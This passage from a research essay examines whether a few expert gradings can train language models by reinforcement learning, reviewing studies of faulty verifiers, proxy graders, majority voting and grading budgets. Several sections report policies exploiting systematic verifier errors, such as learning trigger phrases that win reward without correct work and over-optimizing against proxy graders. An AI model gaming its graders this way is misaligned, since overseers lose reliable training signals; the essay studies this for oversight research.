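where A*(y) is the advantage that output y would receive from a perfect verifier. C is positive if outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the other outputs to the same prompts, and negative if they are correct less often. It describes the behaviour that comes with the trigger, since the policy tends to learn a whole style of answer and not just the word.

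To test the idea, they chose about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs, and did a separate training run for each, rewarding OLMo for using the phrase. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
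| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

A phrase that correlates with correct work spreads and causes a plateau, whether it starts out common or rare. A phrase that correlates with incorrect work causes a collapse if it starts out common. If it starts out rare, accurate rewards suppress it before mistaken rewards can make it common.

Gupta and Joshi describe the damage as following the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but the four examples look more like a threshold effect. The product is about twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify", yet the first phrase destroyed the model's performance and the second barely affected it. A threshold is harder to predict from measurements made before training.

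A verifier that makes fewer errors can also produce a worse policy. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training than when it accepted both. But the trained policy performed worse, probably because the one-sided rewards pushed it to overestimate or underestimate. Expert errors may often be one-sided too. A reviewer might notice when a plan's cost is underestimated but miss when its benefits are overestimated.

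However, people are rarely fooled every time, and a less consistent mistake did less harm. When the "python" mistake occurred on only 80% of the outputs that contained the word, training was still delayed for a long time but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the mistake and learned almost as fast as with a perfect verifier, probably because correct work earned more reward. A policy that gets 90% of the sums right earns 0.9 on average, while one that relies on the word alone earns 0.5.

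This protection is weaker on hard tasks. If the policy can solve only 5% of the tasks, and a certain style of writing wins the expert's approval for a wrong answer 10% of the time, writing in that style earns twice as much reward as solving the tasks does. On the arithmetic task, by contrast, the policy could soon earn nearly full reward by answering correctly.

### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

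Egashira and colleagues also tested something close to sparse expert oversight by replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular training steps. When the faulty verifier alone caused a plateau, using the perfect one every tenth step mostly repaired the damage and left only a delay. When the faulty verifier caused a collapse, using the perfect one every tenth step only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

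The policy usually kept the trigger even when its performance recovered. It learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then rewarded every output, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

This is good evidence that a minority of accurate rewards can correct for some systematic errors in training. But the minority was large. Accurate rewards on one step in ten come to 12,800 perfect verdicts over a run, and on one step in two they come to 64,000. If each verdict took an expert half an hour, training a small model on arithmetic this way would take 6,400 expert hours at the lower rate and 32,000 at the higher.

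The hand-made mistakes and the single task limit how far these results extend, but the studies of real verifiers that Gupta and Joshi review also found that some systematic errors do much more harm than others. When the verifier was a language model that tended to accept stock opening phrases, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". By contrast, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the mistaken rewards did not increase over 800 steps. A systematic error is most dangerous when the policy can reliably produce whatever triggers it.

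### Wrong answers that the model already tends to give

An expert can also make the same mistakes as the policy, for instance because both learned from the same mistaken textbook. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, uses wrong reference answers that imitate this case, since they are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang took these answers from the data that Shao and colleagues had used for their incorrect reward. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

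After removing these, Zhu and Kang measured the steady loss of accuracy described earlier, which averaged 1.5 points over several mathematics tests even when only 10% of the references were wrong. When every reference was wrong, the gap on MATH-500 was about nine points, compared with five in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Mislabelled data therefore explains only part of the surprising success of the incorrect reward. Rewarding the model just for filling in the answer box worked at least as well as using the wrong references, which suggests that the model was mostly learning the format.

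The policy earned 149% more reward on its own mistakes than on correct references, because it already produced those mistakes easily. Its choice of words also narrowed faster. Training made its errors more consistent. With a single attempt, it did slightly better than the untrained model, but with several attempts it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems. Training on correct references increased the number it could solve.

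Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction of Cai and colleagues the true noise rate in runs where half of the references were wrong, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. With b = 0.5, the correction multiplies the update by 0.5 for a rewarded output and by −0.5 for an unrewarded one, on every question. This moves the model in the right direction on questions with a good reference, but on the others it makes the model's most common mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. The average noise rate doesn't show which questions have wrong references. Four other improved training methods also failed to recover the lost performance, and only rechecking the references worked.

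Zhu and Kang found similar harm from real human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of database queries that people wrote to answer plain-English questions, and corrected 372 of them. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were between 5.7% and 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This loss is arguably modest given that 62% of the references were wrong, but the errors were ordinary ones made by people doing a checkable task, and the models were far larger than those in the flipping experiments.

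### Errors on the hardest problems

Random error should also be equally common on easy and hard tasks, but verifiers' errors aren't. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models to judge solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic without seeing the right answers. They ranked the problems by how often the 15 models solved them. The verifiers recognised correct solutions less often as the problems became harder. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers' false-negative rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter.

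Many verifiers worked out their own answer and compared it with the solution they were grading. On hard problems their own answer was often wrong, and 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions involved such a mistake. Grading this way can even make J negative. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier settles on a wrong one. It then rejects every correct output and rewards half of the wrong ones (if they are evenly split), so J = 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. On the hardest logic questions, verifiers scored worse than chance.

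An expert who grades by solving the problem first could fail in the same way. If the expert makes a common mistake, the policy will probably make it too, so the expert will regularly reward it.

How well the verifiers caught errors depended on which model had made them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83, which limits J to at most 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions. The weaker model's errors were often arithmetic slips or contradictions, while the stronger model's wrong solutions tended to be coherent arguments built on an early oversight. If human experts have the same difficulty, their J will fall as the policy improves during training, because they will accept more wrong solutions. Such false positives are the more harmful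 kind of mistake on hard tasks.

Larger verifiers helped little on hard problems. In mathematics, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions they accepted and the share of wrong solutions they rejected) levelled off at around 0.65 on these problems, which corresponds to a J of 0.3.

### How often human experts are wrong

These were all models. Fewer studies have directly measured human experts grading hard outputs, but several have compared experts with an answer key or with one another.

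*ChemExplain* (2026) gave eight chemists the same 600 multiple-choice questions on explaining chemical results, and they averaged 73.3%. One of them scored 94.1% on questions in his own speciality, so experts are not necessarily that accurate outside a narrow field.

Experts also disagree about long written answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Two graders who err independently would agree that often if each were right about 83% of the time, for a J of roughly 0.65. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. For *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts decided whether scientific answers stated particular claims. Their overall agreement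 was 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below both minimum standards the evaluators had set in advance (0.80 and 0.667). Agreement ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, although the immunology figure rests on only 16 items.

Agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because experts who share a mistake agree with each other. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Earlier estimates had put the error rate at 7% to 10%, according to Value The Markets' news report *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. Writing problems differs from grading outputs,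 but premise 5 requires experts to be nearly always right, and here they seem to have greatly underestimated their own error rate.

Some human errors have a clear direction. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, notes that reward models trained on human ratings often favour length and agreement with the user over factual accuracy. It attributes much of this to raters' biases and gaps in knowledge. A policy can easily produce both length and agreement.

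A persuasive model can also change an expert's mind. In a small experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered questions on which their verdicts had differed most from a model's. They adopted the model's verdict more often when the topic was further from their speciality. The experiment doesn't show how often the model was right, so deferring to it may have been sensible. But the result suggests that experts are easiest to sway when they know least about the topic, as would be the case on the hardest tasks.

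### More time and second opinions

Defenders of sparse oversight can reasonably reply that the experts in these studies worked under ordinary conditions. A developer who needs only a few hundred gradings can get better ones by letting each expert take a day and consult a colleague.

A second opinion also adds little work if it covers only the approvals. The expert in the previous section has error rates of 2%, and only a third of that expert's approvals are correct on a task with p = 0.01. Approvals make up about 3% of the outputs graded, so a second expert of the same quality can re-read them for about 3% more work. If the two experts err independently, 96% of the outputs that both approve are correct.

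Some evidence suggests that expert errors are independent enough for this to work. In *ChemExplain*, the eight chemists together chose the right answer on 94.0% of the questions, far above their individual average. On 77.5% of the 414 questions that two or three of them got wrong, they picked different wrong answers. Zhu and Kang had one person correct each database query and another verify the correction, and the two ended in conflict on only two of 600 examples.

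But the gain depends on how much the experts' errors differ. If the second expert would approve half of the first expert's wrong approvals for the same reason, only about half of the doubly approved outputs are correct, and adding more experts with the same blind spot would not raise that share much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, were together worth only about two independent votes. Human experts in a field often share teachers and textbooks, though they probably differ from each other more than models do.

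Giving experts more time has a similar limit. It should remove slips, but may not help with an argument that looks sound to everyone trained in the field. Zhou and colleagues tested two verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, and these also missed more errors when the solutions came from stronger models.

Second opinions remove the errors that experts make separately but leave the errors they share, which a policy can learn to trigger during training. With few gradings, the policy has fewer chances to find these errors. But if 10% of outputs use a style that wrongly sways a panel one time in five, 100 gradings will produce about two mistaken rewards for that style and, at p = 0.01, about one deserved reward. None of the experiments here trained a policy on careful verdicts from human experts for long enough to show whether it would learn from the mistaken rewards or the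 deserved ones.

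## How much a small number of expert gradings can tell the learner

Even an expert who never errs can teach a policy only as much as the gradings contain, and a noisy verifier makes up in numbers for what it lacks in accuracy. The formula for rarely solved tasks gave the number of noisy gradings that do the work of one perfect grading. Turned upside down, it gives the worth of all the rewards in a run:

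equivalent perfect gradings = n · J² · p(1 − p) / [μ(1 − μ)]

Here n is the number of outputs that receive a verdict and μ = a + Jp is the average reward. Suppose a policy writes 1,000,000 outputs on tasks that it solves half the time. A verifier that judges every output and errs at random 40% of the time in each direction has J = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, so its verdicts are worth 40,000 perfect gradings. A perfect expert who grades 1% of the outputs supplies 10,000. A verifier that judges every output needs to be right only 55% of the time to match that expert.

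When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, the policy still learned. Each reward carried little information, but there were so many that together they carried a lot. Hard tasks shift the comparison in the expert's favour. At p = 0.01, a verifier that judges everything can err at most about 27% of the time and still match an expert who grades 1%.

### The outputs that nobody grades

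With q at 1%, the expert leaves 990,000 outputs ungraded. The training procedure could drop them, score them all as failures, or reward each one by coin flip. For each option, the table shows how many perfect gradings at the same success rate the whole run is worth.

| Treatment of ungraded outputs | Worth at p = 0.5 | Worth at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Score them as failures | about 5,000 | about 9,900 |
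| Reward them by coin flip | 100 | 4 |

If the procedure drops them, 10,000 outputs remain, all with accurate rewards. J is then 1 and μ equals p, so the formula gives n.

If it scores them as failures, then a = 0, b = 0.99 and J = 0.01, as in the argument for premise 4. At p = 0.5, μ is 0.005:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.25 / (0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 5,000

The gradings lose half their value because the learner can no longer tell the expert's 5,000 rejections from the ungraded outputs. On a task that the policy rarely solves, a rejection carries little information anyway, so the loss is about 1%.

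Under the coin flip, half of the ungraded outputs earn a reward whether or not they are correct. Then a = b = 0.495, J is again 0.01, and μ is 0.5:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 100

At half an hour per grading, the expert has spent 5,000 hours, and the noise from 990,000 random rewards has wasted 99% of them. Scoring the ungraded outputs as failures instead of by coin flip gives the same J but makes the run worth fifty times as many gradings. "Rate, not fate" is true of both methods, since the average update points the right way, but a run worth 100 gradings would probably never get far enough to show it.

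None of these treatments works better than dropping the ungraded outputs, and in a plain policy gradient none can, because without a grade there is no reason to make an output more or less likely. Giving an ungraded output a reward equal to the baseline is the same as dropping it, and any other constant reward only adds variance to the gradient estimate. An ungraded output is useful only if something else, such as a proxy grader, provides information about it.

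GRPO scores each output against the others in its group. If the expert grades a random 1% of the outputs from 125,000 groups of eight, about 9,300 of the 10,000 graded outputs will be the only graded member of their group. Their advantage is zero because they have nothing to be compared with. The expert should therefore grade whole groups, or the developer should take the baseline from outside the group.

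In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics, question answering and programming. They compared runs that kept the rewards for only 20% of the outputs and dropped the rest with runs that used every reward. Averaged over ten tests and six random seeds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 62.7 with partial rewards and 70.5 with all of them, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.7 and 79.1. Replacing the missing rewards with predicted ones recovered part of the loss.

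Losing four-fifths of the rewards lowered scores by three to eight points. An output counted as labelled if its question had an answer key, so the 20% is a share of questions, and a program could grade as many attempts at those questions as the run needed. The result therefore doesn't show that a small number of expert gradings would be enough. Luo and colleagues leave proofs graded by experts to future work.

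### What 500 hours of expert time buys

The table assumes a budget of 1,000 gradings at half an hour each, or 500 expert hours. It also assumes that the expert never errs and grades 125 whole groups of eight.

| Success rate p | Correct outputs found | Groups that give any update | Information per grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 124 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 0.08 bits |
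| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 bits |

At p = 0.01, the 500 hours yield about ten groups that GRPO can learn from, or roughly one every 50 hours. The expert spends the rest of the time confirming failures. At p = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that the expert finds no correct output.

Finding each correct output also takes about 50 hours at p = 0.01. Developers usually ask people to grade outputs because grading takes less time than writing a good output, or because they want the policy to surpass the people. The first reason doesn't apply here if the expert could write a sound solution in a week. The second may still apply, since some of the policy's rare successes could be better than anything the expert would write.

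The last column measures what a verdict reveals. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the answers are not equally likely, the average information is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. On the harder task, an approval carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, because approvals are rare, while a rejection carries 0.015 bits. The whole budget yields about 81 bits, of which 66 come from the ten approvals. Grading mistakes reduce the yield further. With the careful expert's error rates of 2%, the information per grading at p = 0.01 falls from 0.08 to 0.05 bits.

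The equivalent number of perfect gradings describes how a policy gradient uses verdicts, and a better algorithm could use them better. But the bit count limits what any learner could find out from the verdicts about whether its outputs are correct, if it knew only the success rate beforehand.

Eighty-one bits is a substantial amount of information for a learner that already has the right options to choose from, since ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. An expert could detect with fairly little grading, for example, that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B does better in plain language (61.5%) than with code (39.9%). The expert would have to grade about 41 outputs of each kind, which takes 41 hours, for the observed gap to reach two standard errors.

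The same choice takes many more gradings on a hard task. If one approach succeeds 2% of the time and another 0.5%, the expert needs to grade about 440 outputs from each. That uses nearly the whole budget to choose between two approaches, and someone must already have worked out which two to compare.

Finer verdicts help, such as the scores out of 100 from Ye and Benton's stand-in expert, which scatter by about 4.5 points. If the true quality of the outputs varies with a standard deviation of ten points, and both distributions are bell-shaped, one score carries about

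½ · log₂(1 + 10² / 4.5²) ≈ 1.3 bits

This is only slightly more than a yes-or-no verdict gives at p = 0.5, but 16 times as much at p = 0.01. The gain helps the learner only if working towards the failures that score higher also leads towards success. In the puzzle experiment of *RL Grokking Recipe*, partial credit gave early progress, which then stalled.

### One training problem and two million verdicts

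A well-known experiment appears to refute this arithmetic. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

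The experiment used one problem but many gradings. Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times to fill a training batch, and the policy wrote eight outputs for each copy, so a program checked 1,024 outputs at every step. The best checkpoint came at step 2,000, after about two million checks. At half an hour per output, experts would need about a million hours to do the same grading, or 500 years of full-time work. The budget of 1,000 gradings in the previous example would not cover one step.

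To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 candidates for 500 steps and ranked them, which at the same batch size means verdicts on another half a million outputs. The choice was not critical, though, since most of the problems they tried one at a time raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more.

The count of two million may exaggerate how much feedback the policy used. Before step 100, the policy was already solving its one training problem nearly every time, and after that most groups had identical rewards and gave no update. Some problems also produced their best score much sooner. Training on one number-theory problem took the model to 64.0% in 20 steps, or about 20,000 verdicts.

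But the model needed hardly any feedback about correctness to reach that score. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a bonus for higher entropy, the model reached 63.4% after 20 steps. The bonus alone also raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 40.8% to 47.8% in ten steps, while training the same model on a single problem with rewards raised it to 45.8%.

One problem, studied more closely, asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The solution requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the reference answer is 12.8. Before training, the model usually got every step right up to the cube root, and 57.8% of its outputs gave 12.7. The table shows the model's best score on MATH-500 after training on this problem with different rewards.

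| Reference answer | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.8, as in the original dataset | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more accurate value | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| A large number that the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| None, with the reward removed from the objective | 65.4% |

Of the 38.8 points gained with the original reference, 29.4 came without any reward. The remaining 9.4 points are about a quarter of the gain, close to the share that depended on correct rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiment with a larger model of the same family. Each figure comes from whichever of many checkpoints scored highest on the test itself, so all of them are somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had much of the reasoning ability, which training on very little data could bring out.

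The smallest gain, 9.0 points on MATH-500, came from training on a problem so hard that the model almost never produced the right answer. Less specialised models also needed a wider variety of problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 43.6% after training on one problem, 53.0% with 16 and 57.2% with 1,209.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (January 2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. This suggests that, instead of grading, an expert could write one rich problem with a checkable answer, and a program could grade the learner's attempts.

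### Reusable keys and single judgements

One-example training takes little human time per output because an answer key is reusable. Someone wrote "12.8" once, and a program compared two million outputs with it. If writing a key takes five hours, that is less than a hundredth of a second for each of two million outputs. An expert's half-hour judgement of a research plan applies only to that plan. The next plan makes different choices and needs its own half hour, so the time per output stays the same however many plans are graded.

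The total time for grading n outputs is therefore

time = K + c · n

where K is the time to prepare and c the time for each output. A key has a large K and a c near zero. Judging without a key has a K near zero and a c of half an hour. RLVR experiments with few problems reduce K, but sparse expert oversight needs a smaller c or a smaller n.

Experiments on data reuse support this. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the same problems recurred. The final result hardly changed up to 25 repetitions, but at 100 the models overfitted, improving on the training problems at the expense of new ones. The amount of training mattered far more than the number of distinct problems, and at every repetition the models wrote new outputs that a program had to check.

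Reusing the expert's old verdicts is harder because a policy gradient needs outputs that represent what the policy does now. A developer can correct for changes in the policy by weighting each stored output by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, but for long outputs, small changes in the policy can change this ratio enormously. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token output only 1% less likely, the output's probability falls to 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, of its original value, and its verdict has almost no effect on the update. GRPO limits the problem by reusing a batch for only a few updates.

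One expert judgement can sometimes cover many outputs. When many outputs reach the same short conclusion, the expert can judge it once. An expert can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a model apply it to every output. But writing a good rubric may require knowing the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rubrics written without reference answers trained a worse policy, with a score of 32.0 against 35.9 on a benchmark of health questions. The model that applies the rubric also adds its own mistakes to the grades.

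### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

AI alignment researchers posed this problem before language models made it pressing. In their version, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts but sees its reward for only some of them, and should learn nearly as well as if it had seen them all. They worried that a reward reflecting everything people care about might take far longer to compute than the agent takes to act. If the agent needed rewards for only some attempts, a person could judge those cases, and a programmer would not have to write a fast but crude scoring rule.

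If the overseer costs ten times as much per attempt as the agent, oversight will cost more than everything else once the overseer grades more than one attempt in ten. If it grades only 1% of attempts (q = 1%), it can be up to a hundred times as expensive as the agent before this happens. Whether an agent with so few rewards could learn as fast as one that sees every reward remained an open question. One argument for trying was that even a tenfold slowdown might be better for developers than giving up reinforcement learning.

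Their proposals for using the unrewarded attempts all add information. Easily obtained proxies, such as partial credit for promising behaviour, can serve as hints while the scarce reward remains the goal. An agent, such as a language model that runs experiments or operates software, could also learn from an unrewarded attempt how its environment responds. A language model that writes a single answer to a prompt and receives no reply learns nothing from the attempt, because the answer came from its own weights.

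*TraPO* (2025) applies the term to RLVR. It uses answer keys for some questions and rewards the policy for agreeing with itself on the rest. With keys for 10% of the data, it reports performance close to full supervision. As in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the 10% is the share of data with reusable keys.

### Whether larger models need fewer gradings

The defender's remaining reply is premise 6, the conjecture that more capable models learn more from each reward. The bit count is compatible with this conjecture. At the same success rate, a grading gives a weak learner and a strong one the same few hundredths of a bit, but the strong learner may have fewer plausible explanations to choose between, so the same information would bring it closer to identifying the right one.

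Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to about 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each configuration three times. If L is the share of held-out problems that a model fails and D the amount of training data, their results fit the rule

L ∝ D^(−k)

The exponent k measures how efficiently a model learns. For example, a model with k = 0.1 needs 2.9 times as much data to cut its failures by a tenth, and one with k = 0.2 needs 1.7 times as much. The group size did not change with the amount of data, so fewer problems also meant fewer verdicts.

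Larger models had a higher k, as premise 6 predicts, but the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues describe the pattern with

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

where N is the model's size, and K_max and N₀ are constants that they fitted to the results. A model of size N₀ has half the maximum efficiency, and one nine times as large has 90% of it. By this formula, scale saves some gradings but cannot keep saving them indefinitely. Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same form, although they scored lower than Qwen models of similar size.

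Part of the larger models' advantage may also come from the tasks being easier for them. Every model trained on the same problems, so the larger ones presumably started with higher success rates, and each grading is more informative as the success rate rises toward 50%. That part of the advantage would disappear once developers gave stronger models harder tasks. An experiment that matched starting success rates across model sizes would separate the two effects.

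The skills that larger models learned did not transfer well, either. Training on mathematics improved their scores on other mathematics tests but brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and they got worse on a logic puzzle. This conflicts with the transfer that *One Sample to Rule Them All* reports. It also makes it risky to assume that training a model on easily obtained verdicts in mathematics will improve its research plans.

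Better algorithms may reduce the number of labels needed by more than scale does. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma models on labels that each record a choice between responses. Their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the usual approach trained on 200,000. It updates the policy as labels arrive, and uses a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Extrapolating from their results, they expect that with a million labels it would match the usual approach with a billion.

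Even with the measured tenfold reduction in labels, the method needs up to 20,000 choices. If each took an expert half an hour, as a choice between two research plans easily could, that would be 10,000 hours. The claimed advantage also grows with the number of labels, from tenfold at 20,000 to a thousandfold at a million, so the reduction would probably be less than tenfold for a project that can get only 1,000 gradings. The policy also learns from the scores the reward model predicts for every output, not directly from the labels.

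## Stretching expert gradings with a trained grader or targeted checks

The calculations so far treat each grading as a single reward for a single output. But an expert who explains why a research plan fails gives more information than a score. A model trained to imitate such judgements can then grade the remaining outputs, which otherwise add nothing to training. On this view, sparse oversight works because the expert judgements are used to train a grader, which is then used to train the policy. Other researchers let the policy grade itself and use outside checks to correct some of the results.

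### An expert who explains the score

Ye and Benton used Qwen3-8B to write the short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, to plan the best first experiment for each alignment research proposal. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert on stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 on plans. For each output it graded, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then a score out of 100. The proxy grader started as a copy of the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

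In the most successful version, training went through a loop:

1. The expert critiques 3,000 to 20,000 outputs from the untrained policy, and the developers fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the critiques and scores.
2. The policy trains with GRPO on the proxy's scores for 250 to 800 steps.
3. The expert critiques 1,500 to 10,000 new outputs from the current policy. The developers fine-tune the proxy on these and return to step 2.

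Ye and Benton measure each method by the share of a performance gap it recovers. The gap is how much the expert's scores improve when the expert grades every output, which was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

| How the proxy learned to grade | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving in expert gradings | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving in expert gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
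| Only from the expert's instructions | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| From a rubric based on the expert's critiques | up to 35% | 50-fold | about 35% | 30-fold |
| By fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| By fine-tuning on more critiques | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | less than 10-fold |

The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 expert gradings, a 50-fold reduction, so full grading would take about 150,000. From that total, the 20-fold reduction leaves about 7,500 gradings and the 3-fold reduction about 50,000. At half an hour per grading, a human would need 1,500 hours for the 3,000 gradings, 3,750 for the 7,500 and 25,000 for the 50,000. Even the 50-fold reduction would need three times the 500-hour budget considered earlier, and it recovers only a third of the gap.

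The rubric run used very few of its gradings to teach the proxy. A strong model wrote each candidate rubric from about ten graded outputs, but comparing the candidates took 800. The expert also graded another 100 outputs every 50 training steps to check that the policy was still improving. Better ways of detecting problems might therefore save more expert time than better ways of teaching the proxy.

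Rubrics didn't help Haiku 4.5, which did slightly better when the proxy had only the expert's instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade. When they tried improving the policy's instructions without changing its weights, they recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for plans.

### Scores without the critiques

For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's score directly, without the critiques. It received as many gradings as the fine-tuned proxy that used the most, starting with 20,000, yet in every round the policy began to exploit its mistakes within 200 steps. A proxy that started with 3,000 full critiques could train the policy for 500 steps at a time and recovered about 80% of the gap. Critiques without scores worked just as well, so a human expert might not need to give scores.

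This is the best evidence that a grading can be worth far more than the one or two bits in its score. However, the proxies trained on critiques also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the others gave a score immediately. Part of the advantage may come from that reasoning, which a developer could get without collecting more feedback. Ye and Benton made this comparison only with Qwen3-8B and ran each method only once or twice.

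### How the proxy stops being useful

Training against a proxy usually improves the policy at first and then harms it. The proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall, which is called over-optimization. When the proxy had only the expert's instructions, over-optimization happened within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse, which is why they used so many gradings to detect it.

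Their analysis shows why a proxy should help at all. For a small update, the change in the expert's average score is approximately

change = η · average of (expert reward × proxy advantage)

Here η is the step size, and the average is over the policy's outputs to each prompt. The change is positive if, among outputs to the same prompt, the proxy tends to give higher scores to those the expert scores higher. With right-or-wrong rewards, the covariance between the verifier's reward and correctness is J · p(1 − p), which is positive exactly when J is. The formula therefore extends the requirement that J > 0 to scores on a scale.

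In the experiments, the expert's scores sometimes fell while the proxy still agreed with the expert more often than not, so a positive correlation didn't guarantee improvement. Ye and Benton found that the formula overwhelmingly predicted improvement even when the actual scores were falling. They suggest that the policy can deteriorate suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent, inventing facts or writing at excessive length, which the formula doesn't account for because it describes small changes around the current policy. A proxy's errors are also systematic, so the policy can learn to trigger them, and the proxy's agreement with the expert declined during training.

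New gradings restored some of that agreement. To see what the proxy had learned from them, Ye and Benton started again from the untrained policy and trained it with proxies from different rounds. The second- and third-round proxies closed the whole gap. The first-round proxy did not, because it had learned only from the untrained policy's outputs. The expert therefore can't do all the grading in advance, and needs to see what the policy writes after training against the proxy.

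When an expert can grade only a few outputs, choosing the most informative ones may work no better than choosing at random. Ye and Benton tested two ways of choosing which expert-graded outputs to put in the proxy's prompt. They tried the outputs on which the proxy's own repeated grades varied most, and those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither improved the proxy's agreement with the expert over random selection. The test was limited because they measured only agreement and did not train policies with the resulting proxies. Choosing by disagreement also saves no expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool to find the disagreements.

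### Letting the policy vote on its own answers

Rahman and colleagues tried another way to reward every output, majority voting, which treats the policy's most common answer as correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this strengthens whatever answer the policy already prefers. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. If that answer starts at 40% of the outputs, its share rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong.

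They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition tests. Later the policy's answers agreed with one another more often, but their accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. adjusted the training settings to delay the collapse, but it still came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

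The share of correct rewards can make majority voting look safer than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, most of the other wrong outputs correctly receive zero reward, which raises the share. But every positive reward in that group of outputs still goes to a wrong one. On a task the policy rarely solves, most groups would have a wrong majority answer.

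### Buying answers for a fifth of the problems

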